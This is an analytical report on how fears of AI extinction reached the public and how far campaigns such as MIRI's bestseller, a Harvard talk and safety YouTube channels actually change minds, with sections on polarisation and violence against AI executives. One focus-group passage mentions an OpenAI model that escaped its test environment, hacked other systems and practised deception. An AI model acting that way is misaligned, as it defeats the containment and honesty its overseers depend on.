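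Chatbots also give people a reason to think of AI as a mind. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a therapist with a few simple rules, and its users readily credited it with understanding. So a person who has never seen a science-fiction film could still get the idea of a thinking machine from talking to a chatbot. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It found that one of the main disagreements was over whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a humanlike mind.

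### Warnings from prominent people

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, among others, signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This time the heads of the leading AI companies signed too, so journalists could quote them on extinction as well as on their new products.

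The letters didn't cause an immediate panic, at least in the Netherlands. Dubèl and colleagues collected articles and survey answers from January to October 2023, which covers both letters. But they asked about ChatGPT's effect on society, and people who thought ChatGPT was harmless could still have started to worry about its successors.

Claims that AI could cause human extinction returned to public debate in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which rejects these claims, singles out two publications behind the revival: Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. Both came from people who had spent years in the AI safety community.

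In September 2026, many of the warnings about AI came from the industry. Landymore read that month's Politico poll as a sign that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders told them about the danger, and The Express Tribune also connected the result with those warnings. The timing is consistent with this, but a single poll taken after the warnings can't show that they changed anyone's mind. About the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in February as in late September. Reports of AI agents going rogue also preceded the polls, so even a sudden jump in fear would have had more than one possible cause.

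When made to choose in the Quinnipiac University Poll, more people named humans who use AI to do harm as their main worry than named autonomous AI. This suggests that the stories about rogue agents did not make the deepest impression.

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, yet many believe the ones who warn of extinction. Such warnings may be unusually persuasive because people expect executives to praise their products, so a warning seems to go against the speaker's interest. Critics argue that the warnings serve that interest as a sales pitch.

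### Did the idea spread without its holders?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2000 that if his circle didn't spread the idea of the singularity, someone else would. If he meant only his own small group, he was right almost at once, because Ray Kurzweil and others were already writing for larger audiences. A much bolder claim is that the idea would have reached the public even if everyone who held it had kept quiet. Nobody can test that directly, because they didn't keep quiet, but how the idea spread gives some indication.

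The meaning of "singularity" was changing before Yudkowsky published his plan. In December 1999, a columnist in Dr. Dobb's Journal, a programmers' magazine, defined the singularity as the rapid pace of change and the resulting failure of prediction. In a letter to the editor, Yudkowsky objected that this was not the historical meaning, but admitted that people often used the word that way. So the readers he most wanted to recruit had already seen a definition closer to Kurzweil's than to Good's.

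A newspaper article on the singularity appeared within weeks of the plan. Its writer seems to have picked up some of Damien Broderick's phrases, and apologised on the Extropian list, saying that memes "just keep on circulating". Yudkowsky saw no plagiarism and wanted more such articles, "especially from people reading the Extropian newsgroup". The idea had reached the newspaper through someone who read the enthusiasts' discussions, without any campaign.

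Researchers' own meetings made news too. Fast and Horvitz date the sharp rise in AI coverage to late 2009. They connect it with progress in neural networks and with a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he helped to create some of the coverage he later studied. In a 2009 article from their collection, scientists debated limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. By 2015 the newspaper was explaining why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers but were far better known than anyone in the field, were worried.

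A more exact version of the doomsday scenario has reached at least one member of the public. In a focus group that Nader and colleagues held at the University of Texas, a participant dismissed the Terminator and described a superintelligent AI that is "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" and would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This closely resembles a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. However, the participants were university students and staff, many from computer science and film, and nobody else in the groups thought doomsday scenarios were realistic.

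The fear of losing control of AI spread more widely than the word "singularity". Fast and Horvitz tracked hopes and fears about the singularity as separate categories, but the clear increases they describe are in other subjects, such as loss of control, ethics, jobs and healthcare. The people in Britain who had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans may never have heard the word. They could have got the idea from films, where it appeared long before the Extropians existed.

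The singularity's proponents did little to create the fear that machines will take over, but they probably did more to make it respectable. Without them, executives would probably not have signed a statement about extinction, and serious newspapers would probably not have treated an idea familiar from films as a matter for policy. Most of their influence was indirect, through journalists, scientists and company founders who had read or met members of the community, including some readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The proponents' direct outreach reached fewer people, and until 2023 most of those already had some interest in technology.

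Products draw most of the public's attention to AI. AI coverage in the three American newspapers had been falling before ChatGPT and rose sharply after it. Vinge partly anticipated this in 1993, when he wrote that critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while, until the hardware was powerful enough. But using a product doesn't teach people Good's argument. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may have followed that argument, heard an executive's warning or remembered a film, and the poll would record the same opinion in each case.

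## Whether deliberate outreach changes minds

To find out whether a book or talk changed anyone's mind, a researcher has to compare people who came across it with similar people who didn't, and survey both groups again some months later. Hardly anyone has tested AI outreach this way. Campaigners usually track rankings, views and interviews, which measure attention.

### A bestseller

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was MIRI's largest attempt to reach the public and took more than a year of work. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Nate Soares said that he and Yudkowsky hoped to "bring this conversation into the mainstream", and that he didn't know how many more chances there would be. He asked supporters to order early. Advance orders count towards a book's first-week sales, which determine its place on the bestseller list and so affect how many other people read it.

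The book came out on 16 September 2025. According to MIRI (2026), it placed eighth and seventh on the New York Times list, and The New Yorker, The Guardian and Audible named it among the year's best. Its authors appeared on the BBC and ABC. By March 2026 there were Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions, with three more due within weeks. Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January. MIRI also published discussion questions and offered to support reading groups, possibly with free copies (MIRI, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, 2025).

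Some of this attention came from people who already agreed with the book. MIRI told its supporters that the book might never have made the bestseller list without their help. It then asked them to support *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears, by buying tickets for the opening weekend or booking whole cinemas. The tactic may well bring in new people later, but supporters' purchases can raise a book's ranking without changing anyone's mind.

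A bestseller list also ranks books only against one another. Even if 100,000 Americans had finished this one and all of them had been convinced, they would make up about 0.04 percent of the country's adults, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. The book could change national opinion only through the coverage it received, though it could also affect events by convincing a few influential readers.

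No pollster seems to have compared readers with similar non-readers, or asked the public the same questions just before and after publication. Far more Americans fear extinction from AI than in 2023, but AI also improved greatly in those years.

Evidence from closer to the book's publication is discouraging. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages five weeks after it appeared, the message about extinction came last. They suspect that a title as stark as the book's catches people's attention and then sets off their defences against thoughts of death, but they based this on research into other subjects and did not test the book. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the open letters of 2023 and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

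*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years while warnings multiplied. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60 percent. Some of them work for the foundation and they are closer to the data, so the drop probably didn't happen.

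In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls once asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity". A publisher could test whether clarity persuades people by giving comparable readers either the blunt argument or a milder one. If more reading groups ask for free copies than MIRI can supply, it could also choose among them by lot and later survey both the groups that received copies and those that didn't.

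### An evening at Harvard

The best evidence connected with the book comes from a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised the argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had gathered objections beforehand, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

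*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk that about 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey before the talk and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people who answered both.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. They also rated their confidence in that answer, said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and gave their occupation. The second survey added a question about how much they had heard of such arguments before that day.

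Using the midpoint of each range, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range, but a median can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent.

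| Had heard of such arguments before | People | Higher afterwards | Same | Lower | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing. The table suggests that the talk persuaded newcomers most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The experts' −4 comes from two people each moving down one range, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a decline among experts weak.

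The pattern is less certain because people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone impressed by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before, so the talk itself may have affected who was counted as a newcomer.

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise, because a shift this consistent would occur less than once in a thousand times if the event had no effect. Social pressure is harder to rule out. People answered the same question again right after an hour of hearing about the danger, and they could easily guess which answer the speaker hoped for. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed than the rest, the true average shift was smaller than 6 points.

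The audience was also unusual from the start. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent to a similar question that didn't assume unimpeded development. Agreement about the global priority was 70 percent in a national poll that year and about 40 percent among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend an evening talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than people who would never go, but many in this audience were already mostly persuaded.

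The study's authors were the moderator and the speaker, and the study had no control group or later survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Organizers of a popular event could create a control group cheaply by drawing lots for seats and surveying the people who missed out.

### Testing the message

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, removed the problem of who chooses to attend by randomly assigning 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One summarised experts' warnings, another explained how an AI can follow its goals too literally, a third explained superintelligence by analogy, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control. People read for about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk, including 21 percent who were much more concerned.

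Wilson took this as confirmation that public opinion is easy to influence, but the study had no comparison group that read something unrelated to AI risk. Wilson also asked people how the text had changed them, which invites them to report a change. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. The story scored highest (1.88 for increased concern, against 1.24 for the text on literal goals), but if all four texts worked equally well, chance would produce differences this large about 18 percent of the time.

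The British trial in which extinction scored 14 out of 100, run by Social Change Lab, was much larger and measured an action as well as opinions. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index of willingness to act, at 100, while job losses scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but one can't say how many signatures the messages produced without knowing how many people would have signed after reading nothing.

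The post reports the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than attending a march, and the townspeople were defending their own neighbourhood.

Dangers that people can picture also did better in other tests. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several stories had an identifiable victim, killed or injured by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only invented story, while the others came from news reports. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, tested several arguments for regulation. Only the argument for reining in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform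 voters.

Warnings about extinction may work better later in a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The best sequence began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception, and finally turned to future catastrophes. This sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies, though immediate reactions in a focus group don't show that people would change their votes.

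The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are a better guide to the size of the effect because they included people who read nothing. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 7 percent of the scale's range. That is close to the 6-point rise at Harvard, although the questions differed. Both studies measured opinions within minutes of exposure.

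### How fast persuasion fades

Most persuasion wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation with either an AI or a skilled human persuader.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | about 15% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | about 5% |

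The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. In another of their studies, professional fundraisers and an AI both asked people to donate to a charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

If the Harvard audience's 6.4 points faded at these rates, between 0.4 and 1 point would remain by the following winter. This is a rough estimate, because people who chose to hear Soares might go on to read the book or join a group, and news about AI would keep reminding them of the argument. Persuasion may last much longer when it leads someone to new sources of information or new friends than when they only remember a conversation.

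*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion by chatbots, which can involve stressing some sources or arguments over others. Over eight weeks, this moved users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger from persuasive chatbots, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

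Campaigners face the same difficulty, since survey participants are paid to read a warning that most of them would otherwise scroll past. The result is also some evidence against outreach that relies on hints and occasional mentions. An explicit argument seems far more persuasive, if people agree to listen to it.

### Viewer minutes

Video makers do reach people who wouldn't buy a book about AI, and funders have to decide which of them to pay. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, who later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, tried to rank them by value for money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?*, divide a channel's costs into a total that they call quality-adjusted viewer minutes:

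views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. *Qa* is the quality of the audience, which equals 1 for a random person and is higher for viewers with more influence or talent. *Qf* is fidelity, which covers how well the message comes across and how important it is. The average video by Robert Miles, who has long made videos about AI safety, scores 1, and a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of his. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator would most like to spread.

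Their first estimate for Miles himself was 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of about $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12. With 1 for each of the other factors, he scores

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Rational Animations, an animation channel, got an audience weight of 4. Miles would have scored 126 with that weight and 32 with an average audience. Abramovitch defended giving Miles a weight of 12 by saying that all of the roughly 50 people he had asked to name AI safety video makers thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But a creator who ranked low pointed out that Miles was the earliest, so people already in the field were bound to know him.

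Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while YouTube advertisements buy about 8 ordinary minutes and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10. Before any quality adjustment, Miles delivers about four times as much viewing per dollar as the advertisements, and the rest of his lead comes from a judgement about who was watching.

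The same creator also disputed the data, calculating that his corrections to the viewing figures and costs raised his short videos' score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch replied that the costs should include the creator's unpaid weeks, which raised the total from $8,000 to $26,000. Combining the creator's viewing figures with Abramovitch's costs gives a score of about 120. They also disagreed about quality. The creator put the videos' combined weight at 1.0 (3 × 0.45 × 0.75), ten times Abramovitch's figure, which alone would multiply the score by ten.

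Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet so that readers could use their own weights, and said that the results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. However, simpler figures spread more easily. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justified paying twenty fellows for three months by citing an estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, or "two hours of attention".

Two hours of viewing can come from one person watching a long documentary or 900 people watching for eight seconds each. The formula can account for this difference only through the evaluator's opinion of fidelity. It also has no term for the share of viewers who change their minds, so a video that explains the danger perfectly but convinces no one can still score very well. A funder could add that term by surveying a random sample of viewers and non-viewers a few months later.

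### Citizens who question experts

In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, survey them, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts who disagree, and survey them again. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI chatbots in October 2023, with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities in every country thought AI's impact had been positive, and most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know what they are talking to.

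Meta, which sells chatbots, helped choose the subject, and extinction wasn't the main topic. Even so, the result should make campaigners cautious about their frequent assumption that people who learn more about AI will come to share their fears. Informed citizens may learn about its benefits too. The Harvard event offered objections as well as arguments, but had only one invited speaker. A deliberative poll on superintelligence would put Soares beside an expert who thinks he is wrong, making it a fairer test of whether his argument persuades people who have heard the other side.

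Such events are a poor way to change public opinion, because only a small group takes part. They are more useful for showing officials what people would want after some thought. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body that studies AI and society, collected people's views of AI for the public good with a similar aim. It wants policy to move closer to public expectations, and cites the British exam-grading algorithm and a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud as examples of what happens when policy is far from those expectations.

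### What size of effect would be enough

How many minds a campaign has to change depends on its cost, its reach and the value of each change. The share of the audience that it must persuade for good is

cost ÷ (people reached × value of one lasting change).

Suppose a campaign spends $1 million to reach five million people, or 20 cents each. If its funder values a lasting change of opinion at $20, the campaign has to persuade one person in 100 to break even. If a changed opinion is worth only $2, because few people will act on it, the campaign has to persuade one in ten, which looks unrealistic given how quickly persuasion fades. But if the aim is to recruit researchers or organisers worth $20,000 each, one recruit per 100,000 people is enough. Miles's videos may therefore have justified their cost by recruiting a handful of people, even if they didn't change public opinion.

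A lasting change in one person out of 100 would be a good result for a mass campaign, but very hard to detect. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is about evenly divided, a trial using the usual 5 percent significance level needs roughly 3.92 / *d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d*. That is about 1,100 people per group to detect a difference of 6 percentage points (*d* = 0.06), and about 39,000 to detect 1 point. No test of AI outreach described here was anywhere near that larger size, so a worthwhile campaign and a useless one could have produced the same results.

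Larger trials are affordable. Wilson recruited 80 people online for $125.71, or $1.57 each. At that price, surveying 78,000 people once would cost about $123,000, and a follow-up would cost at least as much again. The organisation 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000, including staff time, on a single AI safety video.

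## Whether mass attention does harm

Even a campaign that changes very few minds can do damage. Anton Leicht and other cautious specialists expect publicity to divide voters by party, to attract people with other complaints who then take over the campaign, and to get moderates blamed for extremists. An older fear is that talking about superintelligence encourages people to build it. By late 2026 there were signs of all four effects, but outreach was rarely the only cause.

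### The party gap

In late September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, Fortune reported. The parties were closer on what the government should do. Most people in both thought it important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and less about harm to the environment.

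The gap between the parties looks new. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a few years earlier Republicans had been the more worried party. Pew asked a different question, so the results can't show exactly how far opinion moved. If they are roughly comparable, Democrats have become more worried while Republicans have hardly moved. Cautious specialists fear that one party will support AI safety and the other will oppose it, but in September Democrats were worried and Republicans were split.

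President Trump gave Republicans mixed signals that autumn. When the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown, he objected that China would gain an advantage. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". AP-NORC began its interviews ten days after the "hoax" remark, which may have contributed to the party gap in the poll. But 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, too many for all of them to be Democrats.

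Research on climate change suggests that politicians can cause much of the public's division over an issue. In *Party Cues in the News*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared American news coverage with changes in climate scepticism. They found scepticism followed what party politicians said in the news, and that statements by Democrats mattered most. Republicans seem to have become more sceptical partly because they kept hearing Democrats call for action. An experiment had similar results.

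If AI works like this, a campaign can polarise the public without saying anything partisan, just by winning over a politician the other side dislikes. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, according to Transformer. Sanders can bring the issue to millions of people, but some Republicans may decide that anything he fears must be harmless. Private briefings carry the same danger, because they are meant to get politicians to act, and politicians usually act in public. So this research is more a reason to choose political allies carefully than to avoid the public.

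If specialists had said nothing, the parties would probably still have split over AI, and politicians might have known less about the danger. Trump was responding to company executives, whose views would have made news whatever MIRI did. Data centres had also become an issue in major midterm races, and investors were already funding candidates who supported the industry.

### Water, jobs and other people's causes

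In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the race to build stronger AI. Transformer's reporter found that AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". This replaced the protesters' cause with one that more people would recognise. The real crowd numbered between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One of its signs read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the OpenAI board's reason for firing Sam Altman in 2023.

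Leicht fears that something similar will happen to the movement itself. The dispute over data centres' water use shows how it could. Residents complain that the centres use too much water, while many safety researchers think the complaint is mistaken. Both can be right, because they may have different totals in mind. Suppose a data centre uses one million litres a day. That is a trivial share of a large country's consumption, but a fifth of the supply in a town whose wells provide five million litres a day. Researchers who quote national figures therefore don't address the residents' complaint, though campaigners who present the local problem as a national water crisis are exaggerating.

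An alliance over water is also fragile because the two sides want different things. If the developer installs a cooling system that recycles its water, the residents get what they wanted, but the data center can still be used to train a superintelligence. The alliance may widen the party gap too, since Democrats put more weight than Republicans on limiting AI's environmental harm.

A focus on jobs is less likely to divide people by party, because most people in both parties want the government to protect workers. But protecting jobs and preventing superintelligence call for different remedies. Leicht points out that limits on deploying AI would leave laboratories free to keep building it. Equally, a ban on superintelligence would do nothing for call-centre workers, because today's systems can already do much of their work. Slowing the development of more capable systems would help both workers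 and people worried about superintelligence, so the two groups could stay allied around that demand. The alliance would come under strain if a company offered generous redundancy payments in return for being left alone.

So far, worry about jobs doesn't seem to have displaced worry about control, since AP-NORC found about equal support for making each a government priority. But Leicht is mainly concerned with legislation, where a popular demand can displace a less popular one even if voters support both. Transformer answers that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so measures against it may need allies to get into a bill at all. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to lead public opinion, but it is less convincing to an expert who already has an official's attention and could lose it to a louder group.

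Local residents were fighting data centres, and unions were bargaining over AI, without help from people who fear superintelligence. If specialists had stayed silent, they would have had no movement for others to take over. But the residents and unions would still have shaped AI policy, and nobody would have raised the risk of losing control of AI.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's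 home* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he had written about "our impending extinction".

These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and other felonies. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said on 8 July that the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

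Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier but had never held a role, attended an event or taken part in a campaign. None of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that a separate group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Members told him it would, and he stopped posting.

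An earlier alarm came in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. According to statements collected in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI couldn't find one of its members and feared he might harm himself or others. It said it knew of no specific threat, but it had alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

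If the complaint is accurate, warnings about extinction supplied at least part of the suspect's reasoning for the attack. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone can persuade himself that hurting them would save lives, and few other political causes involve such a stark trade-off. The risk also grows with the size of the audience. If, for example, one frightened listener in ten million would turn to violence, a talk to 5,000 people would almost certainly not reach such a person, while a campaign that frightened 50 million would reach about five.

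However, that calculation assumes nothing else affects the rate. PauseAI argues that the alternative to an organised, peaceful movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". A group can give frightened people something lawful to do, and its moderators can notice when someone sounds dangerous. PauseAI's moderators did notice one such member of a public server and warned him, but the warning evidently wasn't enough to help him. Transformer adds that climate campaigners have talked about catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is reassuring, although most climate campaigners don't say that a handful of named companies might kill everyone within a few years.

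Other attacks had nothing to do with superintelligence, and anger at powerful companies can turn violent without any beliefs about machine intelligence. Duffy reports that three days before the fire at Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "no data centers". Some of the people who praised the attack on Altman online compared it to the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

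Ideas that reach only a small audience may also do harm. In November 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that people influenced by the Bay Area's rationalist and AI alignment circles might have killed as many as six people. The commenter thought the killers probably had several other risk factors, but that the community's ideas and social norms had played a part. If so, the ideas contributed to violence by people who met them through a technical community rather than a mass campaign.

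### What a campaigner may say

That comment came from an argument about John Sherman. The Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* had announced that he would turn AI risk into "a kitchen-table conversation". The center soon dropped him over the podcast remark, in which he had called burning down laboratories the public's "proper reaction" to the AI race. It said that such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he meant that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut the work down.

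In *dirk's quick takes*, the forum user dirk accused the center of giving in to a pressure campaign when it should have cared about the truth. Dirk argued that Sherman had only predicted what people would do if they understood the risk. Dirk also pointed out that American law treats speech as incitement only if it calls for violence in the near future, and Sherman hadn't called for violence at all. The commenter who mentioned the killings replied that legality wasn't the issue, because a public speaker's audience includes people who are unwell or already inclined to violence, and the speaker has to consider how they might interpret the message.

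Dirk is right about the law, but the commenter has the better argument about outreach. Sherman's job was to reach as many people as possible, so the rare listener matters more than the typical one. He also didn't need the remark, because he could have described the danger just as strongly without suggesting a response to it. The center seems to have drawn a similar distinction between outreach and that kind of language. In June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri as its new head of public engagement to reach "audiences beyond the technical community" (Center for AI Safety (2026)).

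### Do extremists help moderates or hurt them?

A radical flank is the part of a movement that goes further than the rest in its demands or its actions. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Most of the good evidence comes from climate protests.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the climate experiment, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others read that its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers also varied the group's demands, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years to ending all fossil fuel use within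 one year. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and rated that group.

Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the motorway around London. The researchers asked about Friends of the Earth, an older and milder environmental organisation. The largest test is *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, in which a representative sample of French citizens either read about one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or were in a control group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues that compared a peaceful rally with a blockade and spray-painting.

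| Study | People | Support for moderates | Support for the wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues (climate experiment) | Over 1,600 online participants | 73.2 after reading about violent tactics, 69.3 after peaceful ones | No change found |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 British adults | Rose from 50.3% to 52.9% | Rose, but not because of the protests |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French citizens | No benefit found | Fell, and fell further as tactics became more extreme |
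| Anthropocene Magazine | 178 Australian students, 511 people in Britain | Not reported | No harm found |

Extreme tactics usually reduce support for the group that uses them. Whether they increase support for moderate groups is less certain. In Simpson's climate experiment, the increase was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The design also favoured finding an increase, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because people read about one group right after the other. With more time in between, they might have forgotten how the groups differed and remembered only that climate activists throw stones.

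The British result has a different weakness, because a United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests and could have raised support for any environmental group. Social Change Lab points out that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also had the largest increase in support for Friends of the Earth, but did not become more supportive of climate policies. If the summit explained everything, support for both should have risen. This argument is reasonable, although people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about every climate group. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from a funder of disruptive protest, reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. Those figures measure support for the organisation's goals, which grew slightly more than support for the organisation itself.

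Views on climate policies may also have polarised. As awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, people who already disliked the moderate group tended to become less favourable to climate policies, while those who liked it tended to become more favourable. The trend was weak and could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that a protest can increase both support for a moderate group and opposition to its policies.

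Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, may be an example of extremists helping their cause. According to Transformer, the public disliked its tactics, but Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. After the group declared that its direct action had failed, more moderate organisations made progress and won policy changes. It is hard to know how much of that progress they would have made anyway, because there is no comparable country without the roadblocks.

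Simpson found that radical tactics made the moderate group more popular, but radical demands had no effect on support for it. MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt is radical, but its methods are lawful and conventional, so it probably can't count on making milder groups look reasonable. It probably doesn't hurt them much either, which weakens the case for asking it to tone down its message for their sake.

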